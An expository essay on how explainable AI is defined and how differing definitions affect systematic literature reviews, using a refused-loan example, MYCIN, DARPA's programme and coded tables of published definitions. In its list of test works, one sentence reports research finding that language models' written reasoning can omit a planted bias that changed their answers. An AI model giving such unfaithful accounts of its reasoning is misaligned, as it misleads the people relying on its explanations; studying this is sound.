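# How explainable AI is defined, and what the differences mean for reviewing the field

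## What a reviewer needs to know before comparing definitions

Explainable AI (XAI) is the common name for work on making artificial intelligence understandable to people. Authors apply the name to methods, finished systems, a research field and a policy goal, and they have never agreed on a definition. Some include anything that gives a person reasons for what a computer did, while others include only techniques for systems whose workings nobody can follow. A reviewer has to choose a definition, or at least notice which one an author has chosen, and that requires knowing a few technical ideas and some history.

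### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a computer model to decide on loans. An applicant earns 30,000 a year and owes 12,000. She missed two payments in the past year and started her job eight months ago. The bank turns her down, and she asks why.

The bank's model was trained on records of past loans, some repaid and some not. A learning program, rather than a person, adjusted the model's internal numbers until its predictions fitted those records reasonably well. The trained model takes a new applicant's details (the inputs) and produces an estimate of risk (the output). The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above a fixed limit.

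What the applicant can learn depends first on the form of the model. It might be a short scoring rule that adds one point for each payment missed in the past year, two points for debts above a third of yearly income, and one point for less than a year in the job, and refuses the loan at four points or more. If she scores five, she can check the sum and see that without the missed payments she would have scored three and got the loan. A model simple enough for a person to follow directly is called an interpretable model.

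But the bank may have chosen a neural network, which consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The bank could print out every weight, but there might be many thousands of them, and no single one means that missed payments count against an applicant. The network puts her risk of default at 31%, above the limit of 20%, and the bank's own staff cannot tell her why.

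The network is a black box, meaning a person can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens between them. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, treat opacity as relative to the observer, so a model may be opaque to its developers, to experts in the subject or to ordinary users. On that view, even the scoring rule is a black box to the applicant if the bank does not disclose it.

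The bank can still offer her a post-hoc explanation, which is produced by applying a separate method to the finished model. One common kind, feature attribution, scores each input for its influence on the output. If a typical applicant has an estimated risk of 12%, the method might add 11 percentage points for her missed payments, 7 for her debts and 3 for her new job, then subtract 2 for her income, to reach her 31%. One popular way to calculate these scores uses the Shapley value from game theory. The analyst starts with the typical applicant, substitutes the real applicant's details one at a time, records how much each change moves the estimate, and averages the results over every possible order. The order matters because inputs interact, so missed payments may affect the estimate more for someone with large debts. These scores always add up to the right total, but they depend on who counts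 as typical, so two careful analysts can give the same applicant different scores.

Another approach is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. The bank invents ten thousand applicants, runs them all through the network, and fits a small scoring rule to the network's outputs. The rule is fitted to the network's decisions, not to records of who repaid, and is simple enough for an applicant to read. Suppose it matches the network's decision for 94 applicants in every 100. For the other six, it explains a decision the network didn't make, and even when the decisions match, the two models may have reached them differently. Faithfulness usually means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes.

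Afroogh and colleagues use this point to argue against the whole approach. They reason that if a surrogate were completely faithful, the original would be as readable as the surrogate and would no longer be a black box, so a surrogate for a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The argument works if faithfulness means performing the same computation. It has less force for a bank that only wants to know which applicants the network refuses, because the bank only needs the surrogate's outputs to match the network's, and anyone can measure that. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network itself instead of a surrogate, and try to work out the algorithms inside it from its components.

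Explainability and interpretability cause more trouble than any of these terms. Explainability is the capacity of a system to be explained to a given audience, and interpretability is the degree to which a person can make sense of a model. Many authors treat them as synonyms. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) object to this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, calling interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one. But a few lines later they define interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in understandable terms, which seems active too. They also use transparency, which elsewhere means the openness of a system to inspection, as another term for interpretability. A reviewer therefore has to check how each author uses these words.

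### Expert systems and a training game

People wanted explanations from AI programs long before banks had neural networks. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, an expert system, to advise physicians on infections. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules that its builders had gathered from specialists. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, work first published in 1977, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how a physician could question the program. When MYCIN displayed a question, such as whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. In this case, the organism was already known to be gram-negative and rod-shaped, among other things. If the infection had also begun outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that the organism belonged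 to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the goal that the rule served, and typing HOW showed the grounds for a stated fact. When the physician typed HOW about the gram stain, MYCIN displayed "You said so", because the physician had entered that fact.

MYCIN displayed the rule it was actually using, not a surrogate. But it had no stored account of why the rule was medically sound, which badly limited its use as a teaching aid, as its builders acknowledged in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. They also recalled that explanation had not been a primary concern at first. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP to help with debugging, and the group then saw that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Looking back, they gave five reasons for wanting explanations: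 understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A definition of XAI that mentions only users' trust would leave out debugging, the original purpose of MYCIN's explanation facility.

The terms "Explainable AI" and "XAI" came later. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used both for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army officers to command an infantry company. After a mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about his platoon, such as its task, progress and ammunition. The system looked up the answers in a log of the mission and inserted them into prepared English sentences. They cited MYCIN as one of their models, and their system had the same limit. It could report that a platoon would secure the perimeter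 before assaulting a building, but it had no information on why the order mattered.

According to their account, early versions of the first system here to carry the name XAI also explained the behaviour of smaller units. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players' attention on platoons and partly because the explanations exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Some later definitions would exclude the system because it contained no machine learning (its soldiers followed hand-written tasks), but few would address the developers' decision to remove explanations.

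### The DARPA programme

The term "explainable AI" spread with funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Its call for proposals of 10 August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, attributed the difficulty of explaining AI to the field's success. Early systems reasoned in symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps. The machine-learning models that overtook them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA wanted new techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. "Appropriately" matters because an explanation that exposes a bad decision should lower trust.

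The 2016 DARPA call described three strategies, each of which can be applied to the loan example. In "deep explanation", the bank would change its network or the training so that the network learned more explainable features, or would train a second network to produce explanations. "Interpretable models" would include the scoring rule. In "model induction", the bank would experiment on the network as a black box to infer an approximate model that people could read, which is the surrogate. Afroogh and colleagues say they adopt DARPA's framework, with users' trust as the main objective, but they limit their critique to post-hoc explanation and define XAI so that an interpretable model does not need it. The scoring rule therefore counts as XAI under the 2016 call but not under their 2026 paper.

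DARPA also specified the audience, the people an explanation is meant for. Later that month, its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), written for would-be applicants, described the user as an expert in the subject but not in AI. In the bank example, this is the loan officer. The explanation had to give an understandable rationale but did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, so DARPA left out persuasion, one of the five reasons on the MYCIN list. By the programme's last year, the audience had grown. Turek's *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making* listed developers, policymakers and regulators as well as end users. It did not separately list the people affected by a decision, such as the refused applicant.

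DARPA's research programme on explainable AI began in May 2017. Two years later, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha gave the agency's definition of explainable AI as AI systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They wrote that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation.

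This defines a kind of system, whereas the statement in the 2016 call gives a funding programme's goal, which concerns a set of techniques. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nevertheless quote a version of that goal as "the definition" of XAI and then find it incomplete because it omits purposes such as fairness. The complaint is a little unfair, because the agency wrote the sentence to attract proposals. Since "DARPA's definition" can easily refer to either statement, a review that cites it should give the year and the wording. The programme ended in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*).

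### What a systematic review does with a definition

A systematic review is a literature review that reports its search, selection rules and counts so that others can repeat it. Reviewers begin with a question, such as "Does explainable AI help people understand credit decisions?" Their definition of XAI already affects which studies this question covers. It covers studies of people reading a bank's scoring rule if XAI includes interpretable models, but not if XAI means only post-hoc explanation.

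Reviewers next turn their question into search terms and run them through publication databases. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did something similar in December 2019, when they used several search terms to chart publications in the Scopus database. They saw a need for interpretable models throughout the earlier years, while interest in techniques for explaining AI models spread among researchers only from 2017. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" alone will find the Army's training game, which has the phrase in its title, but will probably miss MYCIN, whose builders wrote of an "explanation capability".

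During screening, reviewers read titles and abstracts, then whole papers, and keep those that meet their inclusion criteria, the rules for what enters the review. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study by Hoffman that began with 165 articles and ended with 34 XAI systems from 2019 to 2021, under strict criteria that required machine-generated explanations. The study found that most of the systems gave shallow explanations. We can infer little from this about the scoring rule, which generates no explanations and would probably have been excluded at this stage, however well its users understood it.

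In the next step, extraction, reviewers copy the same facts from every included paper into a form. Their definition of explainable AI determines which boxes the form has. Gunning and Aha list user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental model, task performance and appropriate trust as separate things to measure. A paper that reports only how closely a surrogate agrees with a network would leave all four boxes empty. Separate boxes matter because users can like explanations that don't help them perform better. Turek reported, from studies with about 12,700 participants in total, that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and that the effort of reading them could get in the way.

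In the last step, synthesis, reviewers combine the studies' results by pooling numbers or summarizing in prose. An unnoticed difference in definition does the most harm here. If one study counts an explanation as good when loan officers like it and another when it matches what the network does, an average of their results measures neither property.

Many reviewers report these steps according to PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses). The 2020 version has a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram. Reviewers who follow it give the full search strategy for every database, state their inclusion and exclusion criteria, and show how many records they found, removed and kept. Readers can then see how the review applied its definition of "explainable AI". But PRISMA does not test the definition, so a review can satisfy every item while using the term in a sense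 its readers would reject.

### Five families of definitions

Most definitions of XAI belong to one of five families, though authors often combine them:

- Some authors define XAI as giving explanations, so that the bank's system qualifies if it supplies reasons or details about its working (to a particular audience, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add).
- Others define it as making a black box visible, which puts the neural network at the centre and leaves the place of the scoring rule in doubt.
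- A third group treats XAI as a branch of machine learning, and so has difficulty with MYCIN and the Army's game.
- For some it is a part of safe AI, the research aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, and an explanation earns its place by helping someone to find or stop a harmful decision.
- Finally, some make explainability a cross-cutting requirement, which the bank must meet whatever kind of system it uses, a view close to that of people who claim a legal right to an explanation.

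## Taking a definition apart

Many definitions fit two or three of these families, so recording only the family loses much of a definition's content. It works better to break each definition into parts and note what fills each part and which parts are empty.

### Five things to record

A reviewer starts by copying the definition word for word, along with its year and the exact term it defines. The reviewer then records what kind of thing XAI is supposed to be, which the noun after "is" or "refers to" usually indicates. Six kinds cover most cases: an ability, a set of methods, a type of system, an activity, a field and a movement. For the bank with the neural network, the ability would be the lending system's capacity to give reasons, and the methods would include feature attribution and the surrogate. The type of system would be a lending program with explanations built in, and the activity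 would be developing one. The field would be the research on such programs, and the movement would be people pressing banks to use them. Some definitions include two kinds, and the reviewer should record both. For example, one undated version of Wikipedia's *Explainable artificial intelligence* defines XAI as either a system over which people can keep intellectual oversight or the methods for achieving this.

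The next part of a definition is the object of the explanation, which may be a single output (such as a bank's refusal of one applicant), the process behind the outputs, or the whole model. A feature attribution for one applicant explains a single output, while a printed scoring rule shows the whole model.

Audience and purpose need separate boxes because the person who wants an explanation is not always the person who reads it. For example, a regulator may require explanations that only loan officers see. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) reviews the main groups of people who call for explainability and their reasons for wanting it, and offers a model for choosing and evaluating approaches by whether they give those people what they want. Nearly every definition mentions making AI understandable or transparent, so the purpose box should hold only a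 further benefit, such as trust or accountability.

The last box is for the evidence that would show success. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers derive their measures from their definition. If they define explainability as fostering trust, they should use validated trust scales and observe whether people rely on the system's recommendations or reject them. If they define it as helping people understand the system's reasoning, they can ask participants to think aloud and infer what the participants believe the system is doing.

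Reviewers should leave a box empty when the definition doesn't cover it. If a definition doesn't mention an audience and the reviewer writes "users", that guess will later look like a finding.

*Explainable AI In Education* (Rachha and Seyam, 2023) defines XAI as an AI system's ability to provide clear and transparent explanations for its decision-making processes, and adds that this is crucial for building trust and accountability. The definition treats XAI as an ability, and the thing explained is a process. It doesn't say to whom the explanations must be clear, so it specifies neither an audience nor a criterion for success. The purpose is trust and accountability, but this could be a condition of the definition or a comment on why the ability matters. If it is a condition, an explanation that rightly lowered a loan officer's trust in a system might not qualify. The reviewer should note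 which reading they chose.

### Fifteen definitions from education

Rachha and Seyam's definition is one of 15 that Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, collected from 19 papers on XAI in education. The table below applies the five codes to all 15 definitions, using Altukhi and Pradhan's numbering. A dash marks an empty box.

| No. | Kind | Object | Audience | Purpose | Success |
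|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Methods | Decisions | – | Trust, accountability, ethics | – |
| 2 | Field | Decisions and predictions | – | – | – |
| 3 | Methods | Results | Human experts | – | Experts can understand |
| 4 | Ability | Decisions and actions | Humans | – | Humans can understand |
| 5 | Methods | Results | Human experts | – | Experts can understand |
| 6 | Methods | Decision-making process | – | – | – |
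| 7 | Methods | Models and their decision-making | – | – | – |
| 8 | Ability | Decision-making process | – | Trust, accountability | – |
| 9 | Movement | AI in general | – | Trust | – |
| 10 | Methods | Results | Human experts | – | Experts can understand |
| 11 | Type of system | The system | – | – | – |
| 12 | Activity | Decision-making strategies | – | – | – |
| 13 | Activity | Models | Humans | – | Humans can easily understand |
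| 14 | Methods | A student's learning | – | Predicting results | – |
| 15 | Type of system | The system, its decisions and actions | – | – | – |

Of the 15 definitions, seven describe explainable AI as a set of methods, two as an ability, two as a type of system, two as an activity, one as a field and one as a movement. Another careful coder could get slightly different counts. Definition 13 is "an approach to developing AI models", which could be counted as a method. Definition 9 lists initiatives and actions alongside the movement, so it could be counted as an activity.

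Definition 14 is a worse problem. It describes a technique for analysing how a student learns, finding the factors that matter and deriving rules to predict the student's results. An ordinary statistical study of exam marks would satisfy it without explaining anything about an AI system. The definition seems to describe what one author used XAI for, and a reviewer could reasonably drop it, leaving six sets of methods.

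Altukhi and Pradhan group the definitions differently in their discussion. They put the same seven under methods, tools and techniques, but they place definition 15 with the abilities, although its main noun is "systems". They also leave out definition 8, which is plainly an ability. They describe definitions 2 and 9 together as fostering ethical practices and the responsible use of AI, but definition 2 only describes a field concerned with machine-learning models that can explain their decisions and predictions. It contains nothing about ethics. Marking its purpose box as empty would have made that addition easy to catch.

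Ten of the 15 definitions leave the audience box empty, and the other five have only "humans" or "human experts". None mentions teachers or students as the people who should understand, even though every paper is about education and Altukhi and Pradhan stress that teachers, students and administrators need explanations they can use. Only five definitions have anything in the success box, and none of those specifies how well a person must understand or how anyone would check.

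### Borrowed sentences

Three of the 15 definitions that Altukhi and Pradhan call distinct, numbers 3, 5 and 10, are nearly the same sentence. All three describe methods and techniques for applying AI so that human experts can understand "the results of the solution", which is an odd phrase to have been written independently three times. Definition 3 comes from Farrow's *The possibilities and limits of XAI in education* (2023). Definition 5, from Fiok, Farahani and colleagues' *Explainable artificial intelligence for education and training* (2022), differs mainly in the order of the last clause. Definition 10, from Hanif, Zhang and Wood's *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Challenges* (2021), has "techniques and methods" instead of "methods and techniques".

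The common source may be Wikipedia, whose opening sentence on XAI has changed over the years. It cannot be the version preserved as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which dates from December 2018 or later. That version defines XAI as a type of system, an AI "whose actions can be trusted and easily understood by humans", and does not contain the phrase about results of the solution. A reviewer could look for the sentence in other versions through the article's public edit history.

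Whatever the source of the shared wording, the three papers should count as one definition. That reduces the total from 15 definitions to 13, and the sets of methods from seven to five. The audience column changes more, because every mention of experts comes from that one sentence. A reviewer who reported that a fifth of the definitions are aimed at experts would be counting the same sentence three times.

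Copying can also change a definition. In the table of 15, definition 1 describes XAI as a set of methods for producing transparent explanations. But in the abstract of the original paper, Khosravi and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (2022), XAI "promotes the use of methods" of that sort, which makes it closer to an approach or even a movement. A reviewer should therefore code from the original paper and use another review's table only to find that paper.

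Newer definitions can also come from earlier sources. Blazic, Attwell and colleagues (2025), reporting on explainable AI in education, call it a sub-field of artificial intelligence that aims to explain why a system takes a decision or provides an output. This defines explainable AI as a field, with outputs as the object of explanation and no specified audience. They credit the definition to a 2023 publication called TechDispatch, so it is evidence that people in education accept this view, but not that they developed it.

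### A filter on titles

The mix of definitions also depends on how Altukhi and Pradhan found the papers. They searched IEEE, Scopus and ACM for work published from January 2020 to August 2023 and retrieved 2,690 studies. A Python script then checked the titles for key terms such as "Explainable" or "XAI" and removed 2,473 of the studies.

That should leave 217 studies, but the paper reports 236 remaining abstracts. The later figures support 217. The researchers excluded 189 articles at the abstract stage and had 28 left, which adds up to 217, and then removed nine more to reach 19. The discrepancy is also 19, so someone may have added the final papers back in by mistake, though this could be a coincidence. The error probably did not change which papers were included, but readers can't reproduce the flow of papers from the printed figures, which is one of the things PRISMA is for.

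The filter itself matters more because it removes a paper on an "interpretable" model for predicting dropout unless the title also contains one of the favoured terms. The remaining papers are largely by people who already call their work explainable AI, so their definitions can't show how others who do similar work would describe it.

Definition 9, the only one in the table that calls XAI a movement, comes from Embarak's *Internet of Behaviour (IoB)-based AI models for personalized smart education systems* (2022), whose title contains neither "Explainable" nor "XAI". Definition 12 comes from a paper with "Explainability" in its title, which a literal search for "Explainable" would also miss. Either the script used more search terms than the two given as examples, or Altukhi and Pradhan found these papers another way. If they had used only those two terms, they would have found no definition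 of XAI as a movement.

Other reviewers use different criteria for which studies to include. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* excludes studies that apply existing XAI methods to a specific problem without extending the field, partly to keep the number of articles manageable. Several of the education papers use XAI to study school dropout or predict students' grades, so they would probably be excluded under that rule. The two reviews could therefore use the same definition and still have few papers in common.

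### "XAI", "explanation" and "explainability"

Zhang and colleagues reviewed a different literature, on search engines, recommenders and other interactive information systems. They included only studies with real users, and ended with 100 papers reporting 121 user studies. Their main search, in September 2023, covered eight databases with variations on "explainability" and found 1,391 papers. In January 2024 they searched ACM and Google Scholar again, replacing "explainability" with "interpretability" and "scrutability" (a user's ability to examine and correct a system's reasoning), and "interactive information system" with "generative AI". This added 100 candidates for screening to the 1,391 from the main search. That number is weak evidence of how common the other terms are, since the second search used only two sources, but the search meant that papers using different vocabulary could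 be included.

Zhang and colleagues copied definitions from the included papers and sorted them by whether they defined "XAI", "explanation" or "explainability". They then counted keywords and grouped them under where, why, whom, what and how. "Where" covers the setting, such as a model or a decision, and "what" covers the content of the explanation. "How" covers verbs such as "reveal" and "present", not the choice between text and pictures. Some of the counts are below. A dash means that the published list for that term doesn't include the word.

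| Keyword | "XAI" | "Explanation" | "Explainability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | – | 5 |
| system | 21 | 4 | 9 |
| decision | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| understand | 15 | 7 | 9 |
| transparency | 8 | – | – |
| ability | – | – | 7 |
| user | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| human | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| recommendation | 6 | 10 | 4 |

These are raw counts, so a group with more or longer definitions will have higher numbers. The 45 for "AI" is probably also inflated, because many of the sentences begin with "Explainable AI". Even so, the differences between the columns make sense. People gave and defined explanations long before AI, and authors defining "explanation" write about reasons, features and recommended items, while those defining "XAI" write about transparency, trust and black boxes. "Ability" appears only under "explainability", which is a capacity by definition.

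Zhang and colleagues list "ability" under "why", which treats it as a goal, because their scheme has no category for the kind of thing being defined. Their examples also differ on whose ability is meant. One author means the system's ability to tell users why it recommended an item, while another includes people's ability to understand the explanation. A recommender that gave reasons its users couldn't understand could meet the first definition but not the second.

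Reviewers who don't distinguish between "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI" can mistake consistent definitions for conflicting ones. Suppose an author defines an explanation as a justification of an output, explainability as a system's ability to provide one, and XAI as the field that studies such systems. These definitions are consistent because they describe a product, an ability and a field. A reviewer who put all three in one table of "definitions of XAI" would wrongly conclude that authors disagree.

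Pooling distorts the keywords too. In definitions of "XAI", "transparency" has 8 mentions and "recommendation" has 6. When the three columns are added together, "recommendation" leads by 20 to 8, because half of its mentions come from definitions of "explanation". A reviewer might then conclude that recommending things is central to XAI, when the count mostly reflects a sample with many studies of recommenders. The two abilities in Altukhi and Pradhan's table are worth rechecking for the same reason, since they read like definitions of explainability placed under the heading of XAI.

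Some authors treat "explainability" and "explainable AI" as synonyms. One definition in Zhang and colleagues' sample begins "Explainability or Explainable AI (XAI)" and covers everything that makes AI more understandable to people. A reviewer can list such a definition under both terms, with a note, but shouldn't assume that other authors would treat them as synonyms.

### Eight test works

Codes show what a definition contains, but not always what it admits. To find that out, a reviewer can apply it to a fixed set of cases. These eight are all real works, chosen because definitions of XAI tend to disagree about them:

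1. Feature attribution for a classifier. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, traced a classifier's output back to the parts of an image that contributed most to it.
2. A short scoring rule that replaces a black box. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, built small point scores to predict whether released prisoners would be arrested again.
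3. An expert system that answers "why". This is MYCIN, whose WHY command Scott, Clancey and colleagues described in 1977.
4. A planner that explains its plan. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, discussed how a program that works out a sequence of actions could answer questions about its choices, such as why it did not do something else.
5. Circuit analysis of a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the group of components that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to work out which person's name should complete a sentence.
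6. A user study of explanations in a recommender. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation by showing them to users.
7. A legal analysis of the right to an explanation. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, argued that such a right is probably not the remedy that people harmed by algorithms are looking for.
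8. A language model that gives reasons for its own answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, had models write out their reasoning and found that it could leave out a bias, planted by the researchers, that had changed the answer.

For each work, the reviewer records "in", "out" or "unclear", together with the words that decided it. MYCIN is out under Definition 6, which concerns "machine learning models", but in under Definition 4, which concerns "machines". Each decision takes a minute and depends on a phrase that a reader could easily miss.

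Before reaching some verdicts, the reviewer must decide whether a work has to produce the thing defined or may simply study it. Definition 4, for example, calls XAI an ability of machines, and a paper is not an ability. Turpin and colleagues' language models produce explanations, so that work is fairly easy to include. The case is less clear for Herlocker and colleagues, who tested explanations on people, and for Edwards and Veale, who built and tested nothing. The reviewer must apply the same decision to every definition. Otherwise, when the reviewer compares the verdicts to write a selection rule, they will differ because the decision changed and not because the definitions disagree.

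## Recognising definitions based on giving explanations

A definition is based on giving explanations if a system can satisfy it only when a person or program tells someone something. These definitions usually contain verbs such as "explain", "provide" or "produce", followed by "reasons" or "details". Rachha and Seyam's definition of XAI as an ability to provide clear explanations is typical. A definition that requires only models people can follow doesn't qualify, because a bank could meet it with a short scoring rule and never tell an applicant anything. Authors who base their definitions on giving explanations disagree about who must explain, to whom, and whether the explanation has to be true.

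### Explainer, explanandum and explainee

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) divides an explanation into an explainer, an explanandum (the thing explained) and an explainee (the person addressed). In its example, Bob tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later, his smart-home app notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is the explainer, the failed order is the explanandum, and Bob is the explainee.

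The app and the machine are different systems, and Leue and colleagues reserve the term "self-explainable" for a system that explains itself. They present this separation as a change from all four definitions they compared, although one of those, by Chazette and colleagues, already allowed a separate entity to supply the information. The separation matters in lending. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, wrote about a separate credit model's decision. The letter gave the applicant's estimated risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%, named the length of the loan as the strongest reason, and advised asking for a loan closer to 18 months. A definition that requires a system to explain itself would exclude this arrangement even if the letter explained the decision well.

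It is less clear which of the two systems is then "explainable". By Leue and colleagues' definition, the explainable system is the one that produces the explanation, which would be Bob's app. But their first requirement is that the explained system be explainable, which would be the coffee machine. Reviewers coding such a paper should note which system the authors mean.

They define an explanation as information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding the explanandum, in a given context and with a given goal. "Contributes to" is a weaker condition than the one in the definition they started from, in which Köhl and colleagues required an explanation to make any representative of the group understand. The refusal letter might meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one if some applicants finished it knowing a little more but still confused.

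Leue and colleagues' use of "post-hoc" can also mislead. In machine learning, the term usually describes an explanation produced after the model is trained, but they use it for one given after the event it explains. If a bank used a surrogate model to tell customers in advance how its network would treat them, the explanation would be post-hoc in the machine-learning sense but "ante-hoc" in theirs.

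### Explainable to whom

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of "explanation" and replaced the person who gives the details or reasons with a model. They also added an audience, because what counts as clear depends on who receives the details or reasons. They call an AI explainable if it "produces details or reasons" that let a given audience easily see how it works.

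Under this definition, "the bank's network is explainable" is incomplete because it doesn't say to whom. Feature attribution scores might make the network's decision clear to a loan officer who knows which "typical applicant" is the baseline for the scores, but not to the person who applied. The definition doesn't set a threshold for how much an audience must understand, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that understanding is hard to measure objectively.

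Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' contrast between passive interpretability and active explainability is confusingly worded, but it shows quite well where this family of definitions ends. A scoring rule is interpretable even when nobody is looking at it, but the bank explains nothing to an applicant until it shows her the rule. They don't apply this distinction consistently, though, because they also write that any means of reducing a model's complexity or simplifying its outputs should count as an XAI approach. A bank could meet that criterion by cutting its network from a thousand units to fifty, without explaining anything to anyone. Their survey of about 400 contributions also covers models that are transparent by design. A reviewer who quotes their definition but copies their scope will include papers that the definition, read strictly, excludes.

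Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, draws a similar contrast between two things people do. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes it understandable. The loan officer interprets the attribution scores and writes a letter, which the applicant then has to interpret, and either of them may get it wrong. Zhong adds that a program that extracts the scores only produces candidate evidence for a person to read and does not interpret anything itself.

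### What the refused applicant wants to know

These definitions leave open what a good explanation contains. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. He found that explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

Explanations are contrastive because someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. The refused applicant's case shows the difference this makes. If she asks how the bank computed her score, the answer is that her five points are the sum of two for two missed payments, two for debts of 12,000 on an income of 30,000, and one for having held her job for only eight months.

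The answer is different if she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her. She scored five points and the bank refuses at four, so she needed to lose two. Having no missed payments would have lowered her score to three, as would having debts below a third of her income. Without the point for her new job, she would still have scored four and been refused. The job therefore helps explain her score, but it does not by itself explain why the bank refused her rather than approving her.

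A more specific foil shortens the answer further. Suppose the applicant's neighbour got the loan with the same income, the same debts and an equally new job, but had missed no payments. If the applicant asks "Why her and not me?", the answer is only the missed payments. Miller reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that asking why something happened, rather than not happening, amounts to asking for all its causes. Loan decisions come close to this case because approval is the absence of refusal. Developers who want to answer contrastive questions therefore have to find out which comparison the applicant has in mind.

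Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to answer such questions. In their example, the bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. This describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without revealing the model's internal logic. A system can therefore give explanations while remaining a black box, which separates this family of definitions from those based on making the model's workings visible.

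Explanations are selected, in that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and settle on one or two. Similarly, American law requires a lender's refusal notice to give the principal reasons, but not to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A notice can therefore be properly selective and still not answer the contrastive question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites research showing that such notices often name features even though changing them could not alter the decision, as with the new job here.

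Finally, explanations are social, in that the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to believe already. Miller concludes from this that showing someone a chain of causes is causal attribution and not necessarily explanation. By that standard, a bank that sends the applicant a chart of attribution scores has not yet explained anything. The standard would also exclude a good deal of published work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, points out that many current methods lack the properties Miller describes. Its main example is the heatmap, which colours the pixels of an image by their importance and leaves the viewer to guess what the pixels mean.

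Miller's findings come from people explaining everyday events to one another. They are better evidence about what makes an explanation good than about what makes something an explanation. Even for everyday explanations, Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers he cites, deny that every why-question has a foil, an alternative to which the fact is being compared. They argue that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world. An auditor who wants to know everything that led to a refusal has no particular alternative in mind.

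### The charge of circularity

Most of these definitions depend on the word "understand". In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) complain that authors define "explanation" through "interpretation" and "understanding", and leave those terms undefined or define them through one another. They collected definitions from the literature and from six dictionaries and similar reference works. Five of the six entries for "interpretation" relied on "explain" or "explanation". Biran and Cotton defined interpretation as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, while Dam and colleagues used almost the same words to define explanation.

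Many of the definitions are not fully circular, because they rely on "understanding" and leave it undefined. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of AI, criticises a much-quoted definition by Doshi-Velez and Kim for the same reason, arguing that "understanding" needs at least as much clarification as "explanation".

Circular definitions matter little in an introduction to the subject, where readers know roughly what the words mean, but they are a problem in an inclusion criterion. Suppose a review includes papers whose systems "give explanations", defines explanations as whatever makes a model interpretable, and defines an interpretable model as one that people can explain. If two screeners disagree about whether to include a paper on decision trees, they cannot use this criterion to settle it.

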